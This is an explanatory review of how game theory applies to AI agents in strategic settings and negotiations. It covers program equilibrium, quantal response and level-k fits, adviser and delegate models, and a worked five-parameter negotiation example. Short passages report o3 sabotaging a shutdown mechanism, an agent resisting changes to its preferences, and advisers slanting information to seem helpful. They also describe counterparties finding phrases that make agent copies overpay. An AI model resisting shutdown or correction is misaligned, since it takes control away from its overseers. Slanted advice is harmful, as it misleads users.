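Thin evidence and fast change are reasons to measure more, and they count equally against any new theory designed for AI agents. Magnification means that every model needs to be more accurate. The strongest objection specific to relabelling a human model is that the AI agent's goals are uncertain. A model of a human buyer includes reasonable assumptions about what buyers want, and these may not hold for an agent whose habits come from post-training.

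### Features with no close human counterpart

Hadfield and Koh also list three features of AI agents that do not depend on the details of today's models. One is that an agent might read another agent's source code and choose its move based on what it reads. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, ordinary players would both defect. Suppose instead that each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each player earns 3 points. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1 point, so neither gains by switching.

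This is harder with language models because their behaviour depends on the weights, the prompt and the surrounding software, and developers often keep the weights private. Two identical agents can also choose differently because of random sampling. An agent could still run a copy of its opponent many times to predict its choice, and respond to that prediction.

An agent may also control its own memory. Ignorance can be an advantage, because a threat is pointless if the sender knows that the agent's software deletes threats before the model reads them. Standard theory handles such players badly, since it is unclear what a player who cannot remember its earlier moves should believe about where it is in the game.

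The third feature is that an agent's preferences can change. An agent might adopt new preferences partway through a game because they help it satisfy its current ones, or its principal might rewrite them. The agent may resist the rewriting. Hadfield and Koh cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down.

People can do weaker versions of all this when they sign binding contracts, leave letters unopened or hire lawyers. These features matter most when an agent's software makes them possible. If an agent has private code, fixed instructions and no saved notes, they may not require a new theory.

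### Rational players, with and without errors

The model of a fully rational player is most useful as a benchmark, because it shows what an agent could have earned. It also predicts agents' choices well when one option is clearly best whatever the other side does, but less well when a player needs to be unpredictable.

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on a game where one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. In one version, the first player earns $80 if they match on Top and Left, $20 if they match on Bottom and Right, and $10 otherwise. The opponent earns $20 for a mismatch and $10 for a match. In equilibrium, the first player chooses Top exactly half the time, because the opponent could exploit any other frequency. Raising the $80 prize would not change this.

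When the top prize was this large relative to the others, the models reasoned in writing and then chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies. People chose it 96 percent of the time in an earlier experiment. An opponent who knows this can always play Right, which leaves the first player with about $10 a round instead of the equilibrium average of $18.75.

Foster read 48 replies from three of the models. Every reply included a calculation of the equilibrium probabilities, followed by an argument for a single option.

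In quantal response equilibrium, players make an error less often the more it reduces their payoff. This explains part of the behaviour, because it predicts that players will choose Top more often when its payoff rises. It does not explain the models' choices when the two options were equally good. As the first player, Gemma 4 then picked the option listed first in all 1,440 replies, and the other five models did so at least 96 percent of the time. Foster had listed each option first equally often, so each was chosen about 50 percent of the time, as the theory predicts, but anyone who saw the prompt could have guessed nearly every choice.

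*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) proposes a version of quantal response equilibrium in which the players' choices can also depend on each other. The paper compares it with the standard version on about 200,000 decisions by six OpenAI models in twelve two-player games, and on older data from people. On the paper's measure of misfit, the standard version scored 0.009 for human play and 0.243 for play between AI models. On average, it predicted the observed outcomes at about 99 percent of their actual frequency for people, but only 78 percent for AI models. The new version reduced the misfit by 57 percent for people but by only 3 percent for AI models.

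Even the larger improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a game where each player has two options, the new version has four adjustable numbers to fit the frequencies of four outcomes, only three of which are independent. The standard version has one adjustable number. The standard version fitted 11 percent better for games between people and AI models, but Zhao and colleagues constructed those results by combining people's choices against other people with the models' choices. Nobody played these games, so the results leave out any change in how people play against a machine.

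### Human models with new numbers

An analyst can also keep a model of human behaviour and re-estimate its parameters from AI data. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) fitted a model of level-k reasoning with random errors to one-shot play in 144 small games. The estimated level was near 1 for people and for three openly available language models, but 2.07 for GPT-OSS, which reasons in writing. This approach works best when, as here, people and language models face the same unfamiliar opponent once and the analyst wants to compare them on one scale.

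The main weakness of a formula fitted to an AI model's choices is that it may stop fitting when the model changes. Ferraz and colleagues measured the internal activity of two versions of Qwen2.5 that made almost the same choices, one from before post-training and one from after. In the post-trained version, a stronger internal signal that the payoffs favoured an action was associated with choosing that action more often, even after the researchers controlled for the actual payoffs. They found no reliable link in the earlier version. Two models that fit the same formula could therefore react differently to a new prompt or further training.

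The fitted numbers can also be misleading. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) estimates how precisely models respond to payoffs but does not compare the results with estimates for people, partly because the method does not account for learning during the game.

An analyst can infer a program from an agent's recorded moves, as has been done for rock-paper-scissors, without first choosing a formula for human behavior. The program is useful for facing the same agent in the same game again, but it gives little guidance about a different kind of game.

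### Does a model recall its answers?

Teo's idea that a model plays at a fixed level in each type of game is easy to apply when a model's choices barely change from round to round. It fails for models that adjust to their opponents. His theory paper offers a broader explanation based on recall. Teo writes a person's choice as

human choice = theoretical answer + δ

where δ is the deviation caused by limited computation. If a language model recalls the answer to a famous game instead, its δ should be close to zero. In unfamiliar games it has to compute, and its deviations should follow a different pattern from people's. He proposes four tests to tell the patterns apart:

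- **Conditions:** Human deviations should vary with features of the game, such as the stakes or whether the opponent is identifiable.
- **Asymmetry:** They should be skewed in the direction that a known bias predicts, with a skewness above 0.5. If people dislike losses more than they like equal gains, for example, the skew should reverse when the same game is about losses.
- **History:** In repeated games, a person's choice should depend on their previous one, even after researchers control for the state of the game. A model's choice should not.
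- **Wording:** Human deviations should stay stable across at least five wordings of the same game, while a model's recalled answers should be more sensitive to the wording.

These tests mean little unless researchers fix the theoretical answer beforehand. Where a Nash equilibrium is implausible, Teo allows that answer to be a level-k or quantal response prediction. Those predictions already account for human limits, so they could leave little for δ to explain.

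Foster's results bear on three of the tests, although he did not design his experiment for them. His game comes from a well-known economics paper. The models worked out the right answer, but their choices departed from it as their own prize grew, much as people's did. This pattern counts against pure recall. In another task, the models had to choose each of two options with equal probability and could see their earlier choices. Five of the six models switched options in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, so their choices depended on history. But the models were sensitive to labels and listing order, which is closer to what Teo predicts about wording.

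Teo predicts that when models reason at length, deviations will depend on the computing budget and not on how the prompt describes the opponent. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did respond to such descriptions in the beauty contests, guessing much higher against weak reasoners than against strong ones. More computation does not always help, either. When Foster told Qwen3.8 to choose with stated probabilities, written reasoning doubled its average error from 9 to 18 percentage points because the model nearly always picked the more likely option. In these tasks, the models could find the right probabilities, or had them in the prompt, but still failed to act on them, a failure that neither recall nor a limit on the number of reasoning steps describes.

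*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) describes a better way to separate recall from calculation. A model faces opponents at ten levels of reasoning, and the correct reply depends on the level, so one memorised answer cannot work against all of them. The prompt describes the opponent's reasoning in one condition, while in the other the model has to infer it from past moves.

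### Advisers and delegates

If a person makes the final choice, the AI system is an adviser rather than a player. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) models it as a consultant with its own information and preferences. The user exchanges messages with it and then acts. The user's payoff is their payoff from the game minus the cost of the consultation. The AI's payoff depends only on the conversation and the facts, because it never observes what happens afterwards.

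An AI system rewarded for seeming helpful may emphasize a product's surprising features over its typical ones. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case in which such an adviser provides only accurate information, yet a rational user gains nothing from it.

Users can also lose by trying to correct for an AI system's habits. Suppose a firm asks for a letter to a supplier. A tough letter is worth 10 to the firm and a mild one 8, but the developer's training subtracts 4 from tough letters, so the AI system returns the mild one. The firm can fix this by overstating the value it places on tough letters by 4. But next time, the only tough letter available might be worth 5 and carry no penalty from training. If the firm still overstates by 4, the AI system would rate that letter at 9 and return it instead of a mild letter worth 8.

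The consultant model still applies when an AI agent acts directly, if the user can veto its actions. In a negotiation, though, a veto makes the agent's concessions provisional, and the talks can move only as fast as the user reads. If the user approves everything without reading it, as overloaded code reviewers sometimes do, the agent is effectively a delegate.

When an AI agent acts as a delegate, the analyst has to ask what preferences the principal has chosen for it. Hadfield and Koh recall Thomas Schelling's observation from 1960 that a bargainer can gain by sending someone less eager than themselves to reach agreement. A principal who hires a person has to accept that person's preferences, but one who uses an AI agent could in theory give it almost any preferences.

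The race to the bottom that Hadfield and Koh warn about can arise when principals set the minimum their agents will accept. Suppose two agents negotiate a deal worth €100,000, and each gets its minimum plus half of whatever is left. With no minimums, each principal gets €50,000. A principal who sets a minimum of €20,000 against an opponent with none gets €60,000. Each further €1,000 added to the minimum brings that principal another €500, so both principals have a reason to raise their minimums. If each chooses €60,000 without knowing the other's choice, there is no deal and both get nothing.

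A tough AI agent helps its principal only if the other side believes that the agent's minimum acceptable offer will not change. The principal can choose the agent's preferences freely, but because it can also rewrite the prompt in seconds, those preferences are less credible unless it proves that it has locked the instructions. Committing to a strategy does not always make people tougher, though. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent than in person. It suggests that choosing a strategy in advance keeps them from reacting emotionally during the game.

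The delegate model fails when the agent does not act on the preferences it receives. For example, the agents in Liang and Xu's negotiations only partly used the patience written into their prompts. Liang and Xu also found that the best patience setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. Principals may also be reluctant to delegate. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) tentatively suggests that people may avoid handing over a whole negotiation because they dislike losing control, even when delegating would benefit them.

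### A description in five parts

An analyst does not have to commit to one of these models. For many purposes, five measurable settings describe an agent well enough:

- **Cost of continuing:** what each day of delay costs the principal, and how far the agent acts on that cost.
- **Weights on news:** how strongly the agent reacts to good news (a) and bad news (b), where 1 is the Bayesian value.
- **Reasoning depth:** how many steps of the other side's reasoning the agent takes into account.
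- **Randomness:** how often the agent picks a worse option, and whether larger losses make this rarer.
- **Correlation:** how far copies of the agent make the same mistakes.

The cost of continuing a negotiation includes computation. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) treats computation as a cost that rises at an increasing rate as an agent takes on more jobs at once, because computing power is scarce. The paper also points out that if clients pay by the amount of text, whoever profits from the agent earns more from longer answers. The same incentive could prolong a negotiation.

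Suppose an AI agent is negotiating for a firm to buy a machine from a human owner, and the sale would create €100,000 of value for the firm and the owner to divide. If the talks fail, the owner can gain €30,000 by selling elsewhere, and the firm can turn to another supplier. That alternative is worth €80,000 to the firm if the supplier delivers and nothing otherwise. The agent has three good and three bad reports about the supplier, all equally informative, so a Bayesian who started from even odds would estimate a 50 percent chance of delivery and value the alternative at €40,000.

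A sale is therefore worth €30,000 more than the two alternatives together. The example assumes that each side gets the value of its alternative plus a share of this €30,000. The firm's share is the owner's daily percentage loss from delay divided by the sum of both sides' daily percentage losses, so the side that loses less from delay gets more. Rubinstein's bargaining model predicts this split when offers follow each other quickly. If both sides lose 1 percent a day, the firm gets half of the €30,000 and ends up with €55,000. The table changes one setting at a time.

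| Setting | Change | Firm's result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of continuing | Firm loses 0.25 percent a day | €64,000 |
| Cost of continuing | Firm loses 4 percent a day | €46,000 |
| Weights on news | Agent gives bad news half its weight | About €65,000 |
| Weights on news | The same, with ten reports of each kind | No sale, €40,000 on average |
| Weights on news | Agent gives good news half its weight | About €45,000 |
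| Reasoning depth | Agent believes the owner's false claim of a €45,000 alternative | €47,500 |
| Randomness | Agent accepts an offer that is €5,000 too low | €50,000 |
| Correlation | Any value | €55,000 |

The €64,000 result assumes that the agent makes full use of the firm's patience. If the agent used that patience only as much as models did in Liang and Xu's negotiations, the firm would get about €59,000.

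Discounting bad news helps the firm at first because the agent overrates its alternative and demands more. After ten good reports and ten bad ones, it puts the chance of delivery at 97 percent and demands at least €78,000. That would leave the owner with less than the €30,000 available elsewhere, so there is no sale.

More reasoning helps only if the agent correctly predicts what the owner is doing. A level-1 agent believes the owner's claim, while a level-2 agent expects the owner to exaggerate. If the owner exaggerates by €15,000, the level-2 agent is right and the firm gets €55,000. If the claim is true, the level-2 agent's offer of €45,000 gives the owner no reason to sell to the firm.

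The effect of randomness depends on how often the owner can try again. Suppose the agent's errors follow the logit rule described earlier, with payoffs in thousands of euros. With λ = 1, the agent accepts the low offer less than 1 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of five independent tries succeeds is 3 percent. With λ = 0.2, it accepts 27 percent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in five tries is 79 percent. If the agent's choice depends on which option comes first in the message, as in Foster's game, the owner may not need to repeat the offer.

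Correlation makes no difference to a single sale but can matter a great deal across many sales. Suppose the firm buys from 100 owners, and each has a 2 percent chance of finding a phrase that makes the agent overpay by €5,000. If a phrase works only on the agent facing the owner who found it, the firm loses €10,000 on average. If all the agents are copies and the owners share what they find, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one owner finds such a phrase. All 100 can then use it in the next round of purchases, which would cost the firm €500,000. The firm's average loss in that round, including the cases where no owner finds a phrase, is about €434,000.

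Some conclusions hold for all these settings. If the agent believes its alternative is worth more than €70,000, no amount of patience will produce a sale, because patience affects only how the two sides divide the gain. If the alternative really improves and the agent judges it correctly, the firm benefits however patient it is. Raising the alternative's value by €1,000 adds €500 to the firm's result when both sides are equally patient, but only €200 when the firm loses 0.25 percent a day. The agent's ability to work all night helps only if it reduces the firm's losses from continuing to negotiate.

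The five settings assume that the agent is trying to maximise the firm's gain, which the analyst has to check separately. In the Osaka experiment, for example, GPT-5.4 refused some offers and then proposed splits that were worse for itself. The settings also leave out what the agent reveals. An agent that mentions that the firm's alternative supplier is unreliable weakens its own position, whatever its patience or depth. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) measures this effect by scripting the other side's concessions to depend on what the agent discloses.

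### What to measure again after a change

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Agent Behavioral Science* that an agent's behaviour comes from its memory, tools and surroundings as well as its model. When the firm updates its agent, its deadline and alternatives stay the same, but most of the other numbers in the analysis may change.

When the model version changes, the analyst should measure all five settings again, along with the agent's willingness to cooperate, which has risen between versions in some model families and fallen in others. After a change of prompt, the first things to measure again are how patiently the agent behaves, how it weighs new information, and whether the order or labels of the options affect its choices. The form of the messages can also affect outcomes. When Liang and Xu restricted agents to numerical offers, the buyer's share in negotiations between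 copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 42 to 51 percent, while results for two Gemini models shifted in the sellers' favour.

A new tool can change one part of an agent's behaviour without affecting another. Foster gave his models a random number generator. When he also told them which probabilities to use, their average errors fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. When they had to choose their own strategy in the game, Gemma 4 used the generator in only 7 percent of the decisions with unequal prizes. An informed opponent could still earn 4 to 14 percent more than in equilibrium against four of the six models. A principal who knows the right probabilities should therefore include them in the instructions rather than only supply the tool.

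A firm also needs to run new tests when the agents on the other side change. In negotiations between leading models from different developers, Gemini got 67 percent of the profit as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller, so no single number describes how well it bargains. The correlation between agents can rise when competitors switch to the same model, even if the firm's own agent hasn't changed.

Small tests can miss changes that matter. If an agent picks an option about half the time, 120 decisions measure that frequency to within about 9 percentage points, and 480 decisions to within 4.5. Foster spread his decisions over 12 versions of each prompt with different labels and orders. Without that variation, a preference for the first option on the list could have looked like a strategy, even over thousands of repetitions.
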